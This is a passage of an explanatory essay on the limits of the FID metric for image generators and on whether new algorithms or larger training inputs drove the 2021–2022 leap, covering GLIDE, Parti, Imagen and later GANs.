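Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a program has to resize all others first. The more it shrinks an image, the more neighbouring pixels it should average over. Otherwise fine patterns such as hair turn into jagged noise, an error called aliasing. The usual FID programs for the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch average over a fixed width however much they shrink the image.

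Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how the resizing method affects FID. They shrank the FFHQ portraits with a good method and used them as the reference. They then used various methods to shrink a second set of images, which was either the same portraits or faces generated by StyleGAN2.

| Method for the second set | FID of the same portraits | FID of StyleGAN2's faces |
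|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0 | 2.98 |
| Slightly different, without aliasing | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow's method | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| Keeping single pixels, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 |

A mismatch between two common image-processing methods raised StyleGAN2's FID by about 4.5 points, nearly as much as the 5.2-point improvement on FFHQ from Progressive GAN to StyleGAN2. This mismatch can easily happen if one team publishes the statistics of the real photographs and another processes its generated images with different software.

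JPEG compression also affects FID. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-by-256-pixel FFHQ portraits as JPEGs at a standard quality setting. People can hardly see the difference, but the FID between the compressed and uncompressed portraits was about 21. Compression can even improve a score. The LSUN church photographs are JPEGs, and a StyleGAN2 trained on them didn't fully reproduce the compression artifacts. Saving its images as lightly compressed JPEGs lowered its FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

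These errors have no consistent direction. They largely cancel out when one team tests several models with the same program, and they are most misleading in a table that collects scores from many papers. Parti's team prepared the MS-COCO photographs the same way OpenAI had for DALL-E, so the zero-shot scores are probably more comparable with one another than with those of the earlier GANs. Differences of a few points between laboratories in the 2016 to 2022 record therefore can't support conclusions, but resizing alone is unlikely to explain GLIDE's lead of almost 16 points over DALL-E.

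### A network trained on ImageNet

Inception learned its features by sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Very few of these are kinds of people, so the task hardly required the network to detect whether a face or a hand looks right. Human raters do notice, and they chose Imagen's pictures over real photographs more often when the captions didn't mention people. FID may therefore have understated the flaws in every model's pictures of people, one of the hardest subjects for models of the period.

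Guided ADM and StyleGAN-XL also used ImageNet classifiers, which could improve their FID without improving their pictures. The StyleGAN-XL team re-scored both models with its random network at 128 by 128 pixels, and StyleGAN-XL stayed ahead by a larger relative margin. ADM's score was 1.6 times StyleGAN-XL's on ordinary FID and 2.1 times on the new measure. In this comparison at least, FID's dependence on ImageNet wasn't hiding a lead for diffusion.

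### The Gaussian assumption

FID compares only the mean and covariance of Inception's features, as if they followed a bell curve, so two very different collections of images can get a perfect score. Suppose one feature is +1 for every indoor photograph and −1 for every outdoor one. In a collection with equal numbers of both, the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator whose values for this feature follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect FID on it, although many of its images are neither properly indoors nor outdoors.

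A fault like this would give overly good scores to models that blend scenes together, as the GANs trained on MS-COCO often did, and would hide some of the later improvement. But the example shows only that this can happen. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) mentions research that examined the actual distribution of Inception's features and proposed a more accurate model of it.

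*Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an alternative to FID. KID compares images in pairs to measure whether generated images resemble real ones as closely as real ones resemble each other. It has no bias from sample size and doesn't assume a bell curve. Chong and Forsyth noted in 2019 that few researchers had adopted it, probably because its estimates vary more. KID also uses the same Inception features as FID, and Parmar and colleagues found in their tests that it was about as sensitive to resizing.

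### Five comparisons with human raters

The technical faults would matter less if FID still ranked models as people do. The table compares differences in FID on MS-COCO with human raters' choices. A positive number in the second column means the first model had the better FID.

| Comparison | FID advantage of the first | Raters who found the first more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE and DALL-E | about 16 | 87% |
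| Parti and real pictures found by a search | 10.7 | 45.2% |
| Parti and XMC-GAN | 2.1 | 91.7% |
| DALL-E 2 and GLIDE | 1.9 | 48.9% |
| DALL-E and DF-GAN | up to 2 points worse | 90.0% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because those for Parti and for DALL-E against DF-GAN count majorities of five raters, but this can't explain the pattern. An advantage of about two FID points coincided with an overwhelming preference for Parti over XMC-GAN, but with no preference between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. Even if the five raters voted independently, each would have chosen Parti over XMC-GAN about 77% of the time.

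XMC-GAN had trained on MS-COCO's photographs and Parti hadn't, so XMC-GAN had learned the subjects and framing that improve FID. Yu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they used longer descriptions of MS-COCO photographs, averaging 42 words instead of about 10. XMC-GAN, which had trained on these descriptions, had a better FID (14.12) than Parti, which hadn't (15.97). But Yu and colleagues thought Parti's pictures looked much better, and they called the result a "cautionary tale" about relying on FID alone. They were judging their own model, but their opinion fits the raters' judgement on the short captions.

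This fault hides the leap from GANs to diffusion models, because XMC-GAN also ranks ahead of GLIDE and DALL-E 2 in a single list of FIDs. Nichol and colleagues printed random images from XMC-GAN next to GLIDE's and judged GLIDE's more realistic, but they were again judging their own model. Separating the two kinds of score removes the misleading comparison, but FID then can't measure how far the new models had moved ahead of the best GAN.

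### Real pictures that score badly

Parti's team also computed an FID for real pictures retrieved from the training images to match the captions. The score was 17.97, much worse than GLIDE's, although raters found these pictures slightly more realistic than Parti's.

When the program searched only MS-COCO's training photographs for matches to the captions, its selections had an FID of 6.82, still worse than the 2.47 for photographs chosen at random. Yu and colleagues attribute this to duplicates. The search returned only 17,782 different photographs for 30,000 captions, and FID penalises the loss of variety.

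Duplicates probably explain only part of the 17.97. Pictures from the wider web also differ from MS-COCO's amateur snapshots in subject, framing and style, and these differences raise FID even when the pictures are real photographs. This could exaggerate some of the gains after GLIDE, because Imagen and Parti used different training data, which may have resembled MS-COCO more closely. It can't explain GLIDE's improvement over DALL-E, since both models were trained on the same dataset.

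### Guidance for FID and guidance for people

GLIDE's best guidance scale was 1.5 for FID but 3.0 for human raters. Other teams also used weak guidance for their published FID scores. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* gives a scale of 1.35 for the model that makes Imagen's first small image. Yu and colleagues used 1.2 for Parti, similar to DALL-E 2's setting.

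Suppose FID used only one number per image, and that number had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across real images. Without guidance, the generated images have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID is 0.3² = 0.09. Strong guidance corrects the mean but makes the images more alike, reducing the standard deviation to 0.6. The FID worsens to (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, even though each picture may be better. A person who sees one picture at a time can't notice this loss of variety.

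Imagen's second stage, which enlarges the small image from the first stage, shows the same conflict. Its developers could add noise to the small image before enlarging it. Adding none always gave the best FID, but they generally added some to get their best pictures.

FID therefore understates the step from DALL-E, which used no guidance, to GLIDE. GLIDE's published FID of 12.24 was measured on weakly guided images, so it leaves out much of the 171-point Elo gain in realism that came from strong guidance. FID can't be understating the step from GLIDE to DALL-E 2 by much in the same way, since both used guidance and raters compared them directly.

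It makes sense for FID to measure variety as well as realism, because variety matters to a user who wants several different pictures for one prompt. But FID combines the two in one number, so a reader can't tell which has improved.

### DALL-E's blur test

DALL-E's autoencoder loses fine detail, and Ramesh and colleagues tested how much this hurt its FID. They blurred the validation photographs and every model's images by the same amount, then computed FID again. A slight blur moved DALL-E from up to two points behind the best earlier model in the comparison to about six points ahead, and more blur tended to widen its lead.

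The human ratings match the FID scores computed on blurred images better than the ordinary FID scores. However, CLIP had selected the DALL-E images that raters saw, and the blur test didn't include XMC-GAN.

FID gives so much weight to fine texture that it hides DALL-E's progress and exaggerates GLIDE's. On ordinary FID, the zero-shot series looks nearly flat through most of 2021 and then drops by more than half, partly because GLIDE restored detail that DALL-E had lost. If FID had given less weight to texture, more of the improvement would have appeared in early 2021 and less in December.

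But the blurred score isn't fully correct either, because people also care about texture. Raters liked GLIDE's images less after the images had been passed through DALL-E's autoencoder. GLIDE's gain in detail was real, but FID seems to have weighted it too heavily relative to the arrangement of the scene.

### Two text encoders with the same score

In the Imagen team's tests, the T5-XXL and CLIP text encoders had about the same FID on MS-COCO, but raters clearly preferred T5-XXL on DrawBench. This is weaker evidence against FID than it seems, because the prompts and the models changed along with the scoring method. The 300-million-parameter models used for the MS-COCO comparison did badly on DrawBench, so the team trained billion-parameter versions for the raters. Raters might also have found the two encoders equal on MS-COCO's simple captions.

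The result does show that a model could become much better at following difficult prompts without any change in its MS-COCO FID, the standard benchmark. If prompt fidelity jumped in May 2022, when Google presented Imagen, FID scores would not have shown it.

### How researchers measure quality now

Researchers still use FID on ImageNet, where the remaining differences are tiny and leave little room to show progress. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*, from November 2026, reports an FID of 2.08 at 256 by 256 pixels, the lowest in its comparison among models with at most 250 million parameters. StyleGAN-XL had reached 2.30 almost five years earlier. Larger models may do better, so these two scores don't mean the field stood still.

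The paper uses differences of this size to choose between designs. Its predecessor scored 2.23, one change brought that to 2.15 and another to 2.08. The paper averages five evaluation runs for its main comparison with the predecessor, which reduces random variation. But when Parmar and colleagues switched both real and generated faces to another common resizing method, StyleGAN2's FID fell from 2.98 to 2.75. That change is larger than the whole improvement from 2.23 to 2.08, so such small gains are meaningful only within one paper that scores all its models the same way.

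For text-to-image models, the same paper uses prompt-following tests. In GenEval, a program detects the objects in each picture and checks their number, colour and position against a short prompt. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and a model answers questions about the pictures. These tests measure how well a picture matches its prompt, which FID does not measure, but their scores depend on the checking model. Yu and colleagues gave the same warning about their captioning test in 2022, and CLIP guidance had already shown that a generator can raise an automatic score without pleasing people.

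GenEval scores are also nearing the maximum. A model with only 218 million parameters scored 0.87 out of 1 in the November 2026 paper, higher than some models with around a billion. The prompts are simple, so a high score doesn't mean a model can handle a complicated scene.

Preference arenas such as Artificial Analysis and Arena go back to human judgement. Parmar and colleagues point out that small differences in study design, such as the interface or the payment, make human ratings hard to compare across papers. An arena avoids much of this by testing all its models in the same way, and it can include old ones. On Artificial Analysis in September 2026, DALL-E 2 ranked above Stable Diffusion 1.5, although Stable Diffusion had a slightly better zero-shot FID. DALL-E 2's FID is for OpenAI's research version, not the one the public used, but this is another case where people didn't prefer the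 model with the better FID.

Arenas also have faults. A vote doesn't show whether the voter chose the more accurate picture or the prettier one. Ratings also depend on which prompts and rival models the site includes, so the gap between the same two models can change from one edition to the next. Today's voters may also judge the models of 2022 by different standards than raters did at the time, because they have since seen far better pictures.

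## Whether new algorithms or larger inputs caused the leap

Better algorithms explain most of the gain in realism on everyday scenes, while larger inputs (parameters, training data and computation) mattered more for covering a wider range of subjects and handling difficult prompts. The first DALL-E greatly increased these inputs in January 2021. GLIDE's large gain came eleven months later, without more data or training computation. Diffusion was probably not essential, because GANs and autoregressive models later beat the best diffusion scores of 2021, though with some help from diffusion research.

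### When the inputs jumped

The table lists the inputs of seven systems. Training computation is measured in arithmetic operations, and a dash means there is no good basis for a figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training images with text | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN, January 2021 | 166 million | about 80,000 | – |
| DALL-E, January 2021 | 12 billion | 250 million | 2 × 10²² per pass through the data |
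| GLIDE, December 2021 | 5 billion | 250 million | about the same total as DALL-E |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | over 4.5 billion | 250 million | – |
| Imagen, May 2022 | 3 billion, plus 4.6 billion in the text encoder | 860 million | – |
| Parti, June 2022 | 20 billion | about 4 billion | 4.5 × 10²³ |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | about 1 billion | a subset of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion | 5 × 10²² |

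The computation figures are rough. A common rule for transformers is six operations per parameter per token. Parti has 20 billion parameters and trained on about 3.7 billion images of 1,024 tokens each, so its total is 6 × 20 billion × 1,024 × 3.7 billion, or about 4.5 × 10²³ operations. Stable Diffusion's figure assumes that its processors ran at 30% of their top speed for 150,000 hours. Epoch AI's database *AI Models* counts a model as large-scale if its training took more than 10²³ operations, which by these estimates includes Parti but not Stable Diffusion.

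DALL-E had about 70 times as many parameters as XMC-GAN and about 3,000 times as many training images, although Google and OpenAI presented the two models in the same month. OpenAI's inputs hardly grew over the next fifteen months. GLIDE and the research version of DALL-E 2 used DALL-E's dataset, and both had fewer parameters than DALL-E. The largest improvement in zero-shot scores therefore came while inputs were hardly growing. The earlier increase was probably still necessary, since GLIDE could not have learned such a wide range of subjects from MS-COCO's photographs.

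Training data grew again in 2022, but Imagen outperformed GLIDE without a larger image network or a longer training run. Both teams trained their main model for 2.5 million steps on batches of 2,048 images. The image network within that model had about 2 billion parameters in Imagen and 2.3 billion in GLIDE. Imagen's FID, a score where lower is better, was 7.27, compared with GLIDE's 12.24. The improvement must have come from Imagen's more varied data, its text encoder and its other design changes.

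### Guidance against size in GLIDE

To test whether their large GLIDE model had been worth training, Nichol and colleagues trained a version with 300 million parameters on the same data. People then compared images from both models, made with and without guidance. With guidance, each model used the strength that raters had preferred for it. The table gives the Elo scores.

| Main model | Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
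|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | No | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million parameters | Yes | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | No | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | Yes | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Guidance added 160 points to the small model's photorealism score and 157 to the large model's. Making the model twelve times larger added 108 points without guidance and 105 with it. The two gains were almost independent, and guidance added about one and a half times as many points as the increase in size.

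The small model with guidance beat the large one without it by 52 points for photorealism and 98 for caption match, which correspond to win rates of about 57% and 64%. Guidance doubles the computation needed to generate an image, but the small guided model still needed far less than the large unguided one. If every doubling of the parameters added the same number of points, OpenAI would have needed a model about forty times larger to match the effect of guidance on photorealism.

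The comparison probably overstates the effect of model size. Nichol and colleagues trained the large model for 2.5 million steps, but gave the small model the same settings as their public filtered version, which trained for 1.1 million steps before its final adjustments. Some of the 105 points may therefore come from longer training. Longer training is also a larger input, so the result still suggests that guidance contributed more than larger inputs.

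Guidance improves images only up to a certain strength, whereas a laboratory with enough money can keep adding parameters. Raters liked GLIDE's images less when guidance was stronger than the best setting. Guidance also couldn't fully replace size in matching images to captions, since the large model led by 109 points without guidance and still led by 70 with it.

### Parti at four sizes

The best evidence for larger inputs comes from Parti, which Yu and colleagues trained at four sizes. All four models used the same mixture of datasets, image tokenizer and method of choosing the best of 16 images. The last column shows how much zero-shot FID fell per doubling of the parameter count.

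| Parameters | Zero-shot FID | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | – |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 13% |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 4% |

Increasing model size alone halved the FID, but with quickly diminishing returns. Part of the slowdown comes from the test, since even real photographs score 2.47. Human raters noticed a bigger difference between the two largest models than the FID scores reflect. On PartiPrompts, most raters preferred the 20-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion one in 56.8% of pairs for realism and 62.7% for caption match.

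The largest model's advantage was greatest on prompts that involved writing, unusual viewpoints or imagination, and there was no clear difference for fruit, vegetables and plants. When the prompt called for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a blend of several two-seaters from the 1960s. Only the 20-billion-parameter model drew the right car. It also wrote "Very Deep Learning" correctly on a sign. Extra parameters seem to have helped most where the picture depended on specific knowledge or exact details.

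Parti's smallest model is also evidence that new algorithms contributed to the leap. Its FID was half DALL-E's score of about 28, although DALL-E had 12 billion parameters, 34 times as many. If the small model trained for as long as the largest Parti model, it used about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a third of what DALL-E needed for one pass through its data. But the two systems also differed in most other respects. Parti had a better autoencoder (whose parameters the table above leaves out), a separate text encoder, guidance and a much larger dataset, with some captions written by another model. DALL-E had an advantage only in image selection, since it chose from 512 candidates instead of 16.

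Because the dataset was larger, this comparison alone can't separate the effect of algorithms from that of inputs. But GLIDE scored 12.24 with DALL-E's data and about as much computation, so better algorithms alone could produce an improvement of this size.

Parameter counts explain even less of the gap between DALL-E and the full Parti. Interpolating between the two largest sizes in the table, a Parti with 12 billion parameters, the same number as DALL-E, would have scored about 7.5. It would have kept nearly all of the full model's improvement on DALL-E's score of 28.

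### Larger text encoders in Imagen

The Imagen team found that the effect of extra parameters depended on where they were added. The team trained small diffusion models of 300 million parameters with eight text encoders: two sizes of the language model BERT, five sizes of T5, and CLIP's encoder. BERT had been trained on about a fortieth as much text as T5. Larger versions of T5 improved FID and the match between images and captions.

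The team then enlarged the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters, training each version for 400,000 steps. This helped too, but *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* reports that enlarging the text encoder helped significantly more. The paper shows these results as curves of CLIP score against FID, so it gives no equivalent of GLIDE's Elo points.

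A larger text encoder improved Imagen with very little new computation because Google had already trained T5 for other purposes and did not train it further for Imagen. Imagen therefore benefited from the extensive training on text that T5-XXL, with its 4.6 billion parameters, had already received.

The gain from Imagen's text encoder, T5-XXL, is hard to classify. The encoder was a much larger input in parameters and training text, but choosing it was also an improvement in Imagen's design. Language models of this kind were available before 2022, and the new discovery was how well one trained only on text worked for generating images.

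Some design changes also have the same effect as extra computation. In one of its models for enlarging images, the Imagen team moved parameters to the layers that handle small versions of the image and reordered some operations. The revised network ran two to three times as many training steps per second as the older design. A team with the same computing budget could therefore run more training steps, a gain that would not show up in a count of processor-hours.

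Gwern argued in 2022 that scaling up image generators would still improve them, and that laboratories could use ten times the computation without wasting it. But he also proposed using a language model in place of CLIP, whose smallest text encoder had only about 60 million parameters, so his argument for scale partly relied on a change of design.

### What more data contributed

No experiment on these systems varied the amount of data while holding everything else fixed. The closest comparison is between the 300-million-parameter GLIDE and the filtered public version of the same size, which was trained on a different, smaller set of images. Both could often make realistic pictures, but the filtered model was much worse at combining unusual ideas.

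The filtered model was also worse at drawing an orange triangle or a recycling symbol, though the filters hadn't targeted either. Nichol and colleagues thought this was probably because its dataset was smaller. The evidence is weak, since it comes from selected prompts and the datasets differed in content as well as size. But it suggests that adding data did more to widen the range of things a model could draw than to make ordinary pictures more realistic.

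How many times a model trains on each image also matters when comparing datasets. GLIDE went through its data about 20 times and Imagen about six times, while Parti processed 3.7 billion examples, less than one full pass through its data. Parti's advantage over GLIDE was a more varied dataset, about 16 times as large, although it processed fewer images in total during training.

### GANs after 2022

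If diffusion was essential to the leap, other kinds of generator should have fallen short of the same quality with comparable resources. StyleGAN-XL had already beaten the 2021 diffusion model on ImageNet, but it could not take prompts. In 2023, GigaGAN and StyleGAN-T extended GANs to large-scale text-to-image generation. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) objects that each of these projects tuned a single large model for its task. Such a result shows that a large GAN can work, but not that GANs improve reliably as they grow.

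Hyun and colleagues trained GANs of four sizes, using transformers for both the generator and the discriminator. The generator's early layers did almost nothing, because the discriminator evaluated only the final image and the last layers could produce most of it. Larger models also became unstable with the settings that suited smaller ones.

To make the early layers useful, the team took rough images from four points in the generator and added noise to all but the last, with the most noise on the earliest. The discriminator compared them with real images carrying the same amounts of noise. Only the overall layout remained visible through the heavy noise, so the early layers had to get it right. For stability, the team reduced the learning rate in proportion to the width of the network. It also adopted a loss that scores real and generated images relative to each other, taken from R3GAN,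 a simplified GAN from 2024.

With these changes, larger models did better. After 20 passes through ImageNet, FID fell from 15.24 with a generator of 29 million parameters to 9.53 with 117 million, 4.60 with 409 million and 4.02 with 602 million. The team's fitted curve implies that doubling training computation cuts FID by about 27%. The curve is based on only four points, but it contradicts the idea that GANs can't benefit from scale.

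After longer training, the largest model reached an FID of 2.18. The table compares it with other recent models that Hyun and colleagues list for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. ADM, the diffusion model that overtook BigGAN in 2021, had a best score of 3.94.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Generation steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-XL/2 (Hyun and colleagues) | GAN | 602 million | 1 | 2.18 |
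| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | 2 billion | 10 | 1.92 |
| MAR-H | Autoregressive with a small diffusion model | 943 million | 256 | 1.55 |
| LightningDiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 675 million | 250 | 1.35 |

All three families have passed the 2021 diffusion record, although diffusion still has the best score in this comparison. The GAN's main advantage is speed. On the same graphics card, it generated an image in 0.08 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for an older diffusion transformer of similar size and quality.

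ImageNet scores can favour GANs whose discriminators use networks trained on ImageNet, as StyleGAN-XL's do. Hyun and colleagues checked this with a version of FID that uses CLIP's features. Their GAN scored 1.86 and StyleGAN-XL scored 2.62 (lower is better), so their GAN's result doesn't seem to depend on using standard FID.

The evidence is less favourable to GANs for generating images from captions. Among models trained on MS-COCO, Hyun and colleagues' text-to-image GAN had an FID of 7.98, slightly better than LAFITE's 8.12 and XMC-GAN's 9.33 from 2021. The best diffusion model in the same comparison scored 5.4. Hyun and colleagues describe their model as a first attempt with little tuning, so the gap may shrink. For now, diffusion does better here on a small captioned dataset, without web-scale image data.

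A test on faces was a fairer comparison. The team trained a GAN and a diffusion transformer with generators of the same size on the same number of images. The GAN's FID was 9.74 and the diffusion model's was 10.49 (lower is better). However, GANs have always been well suited to faces, and the GAN takes about five times as long to train per image because its discriminator must be trained too.

### Why researchers left GANs

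*GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* disputes the claim that diffusion models scale better and more stably than GANs, arguing that it is unproven and false. Hyun and colleagues' scaling results support part of this argument, as does BigGAN's stable training on 292 million photographs in 2018. Researchers moved to diffusion before anyone had tested a GAN with as much data and computation as DALL-E used.

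The evidence is stronger for the claim that diffusion models are more stable to train than GANs. When Hyun and colleagues trained their second-smallest GAN with the learning rate of the smallest, its FID (lower is better), measured on 5,000 images, was 56.7 instead of 15.6. Diffusion transformers could use the same settings at every size. A laboratory spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on one training run has good reason to prefer the method less likely to fail, even if both could eventually produce equally good pictures.

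Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, gives a similar explanation in Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. Colleagues had objected from the start that training one neural network was hard enough without training a second one inside the process. Goodfellow thinks other methods eventually replaced GANs largely because they avoid that complication. On this account, diffusion helped by making good results easier to get.

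### Autoregressive and hybrid models

By June 2022, Parti, an autoregressive model, had matched Imagen's FID. Later autoregressive models also did well with human voters. Infinity 8B, an open model from February 2025, had the same rating as Midjourney v6 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of September 2026.

Some of the strongest commercial models may also have moved away from pure diffusion. Gwern describes Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 as "seemingly autoregressive" and credits them with writing long passages of text accurately. This description of their designs is an outsider's inference.

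Comparing newer models with those of 2022 is also difficult because commercial inputs have probably grown. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* says that several diffusion-based image and video products may have been trained with close to the largest amounts of computation in use. A newer model's lead could come from its design, its size or both.

Hybrid models make the distinction even less clear. MAR-H predicts parts of the image one after another, like an autoregressive model, but uses a small diffusion model to produce each part, so it doesn't need to represent the image with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The success of such models suggests that removing noise is useful even when it isn't the main way of generating the picture.

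### How much the rivals borrowed

A defender of diffusion can reply that these later models succeeded with methods from diffusion research. Parti used classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans had invented for diffusion models. Hyun and colleagues' GAN works on latents from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and its text-to-image version takes in captions the way a later diffusion transformer does. The GAN also uses graded noise levels similar to those in diffusion training.

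It also trains its discriminator to produce features like those of a large pretrained vision network, partly following recent diffusion research. In a test on the smallest model, this training reduced FID, measured on 5,000 images, from 39.0 to 22.1.

The historical evidence strongly supports the reply, especially for guidance. Before GLIDE, nobody had shown a comparable gain from guidance in a text-to-image GAN or autoregressive model, and in GLIDE's own test, guidance helped more than having twelve times as many parameters. Without diffusion research, the other model families might have improved more slowly in 2022.

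This is weaker evidence that the pictures required diffusion. None of the borrowed methods requires a model to generate images by removing noise step by step, and diffusion researchers had also borrowed from GANs. The largest improvement to ADM's network came from BigGAN's blocks. Latent diffusion's autoencoder used a discriminator to keep its pictures sharp, and GANs had used features from pretrained vision networks before diffusion models did.

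Shirvani attributes the field's progress to algorithms, data and computation together, without saying how much each contributed. GLIDE's test partly separates these contributions for one system, and Parti's four model sizes do so for another. The experiment missing for GANs is one that trains a GAN in 2021 on DALL-E's 250 million text-image pairs, with as much computation as DALL-E used.
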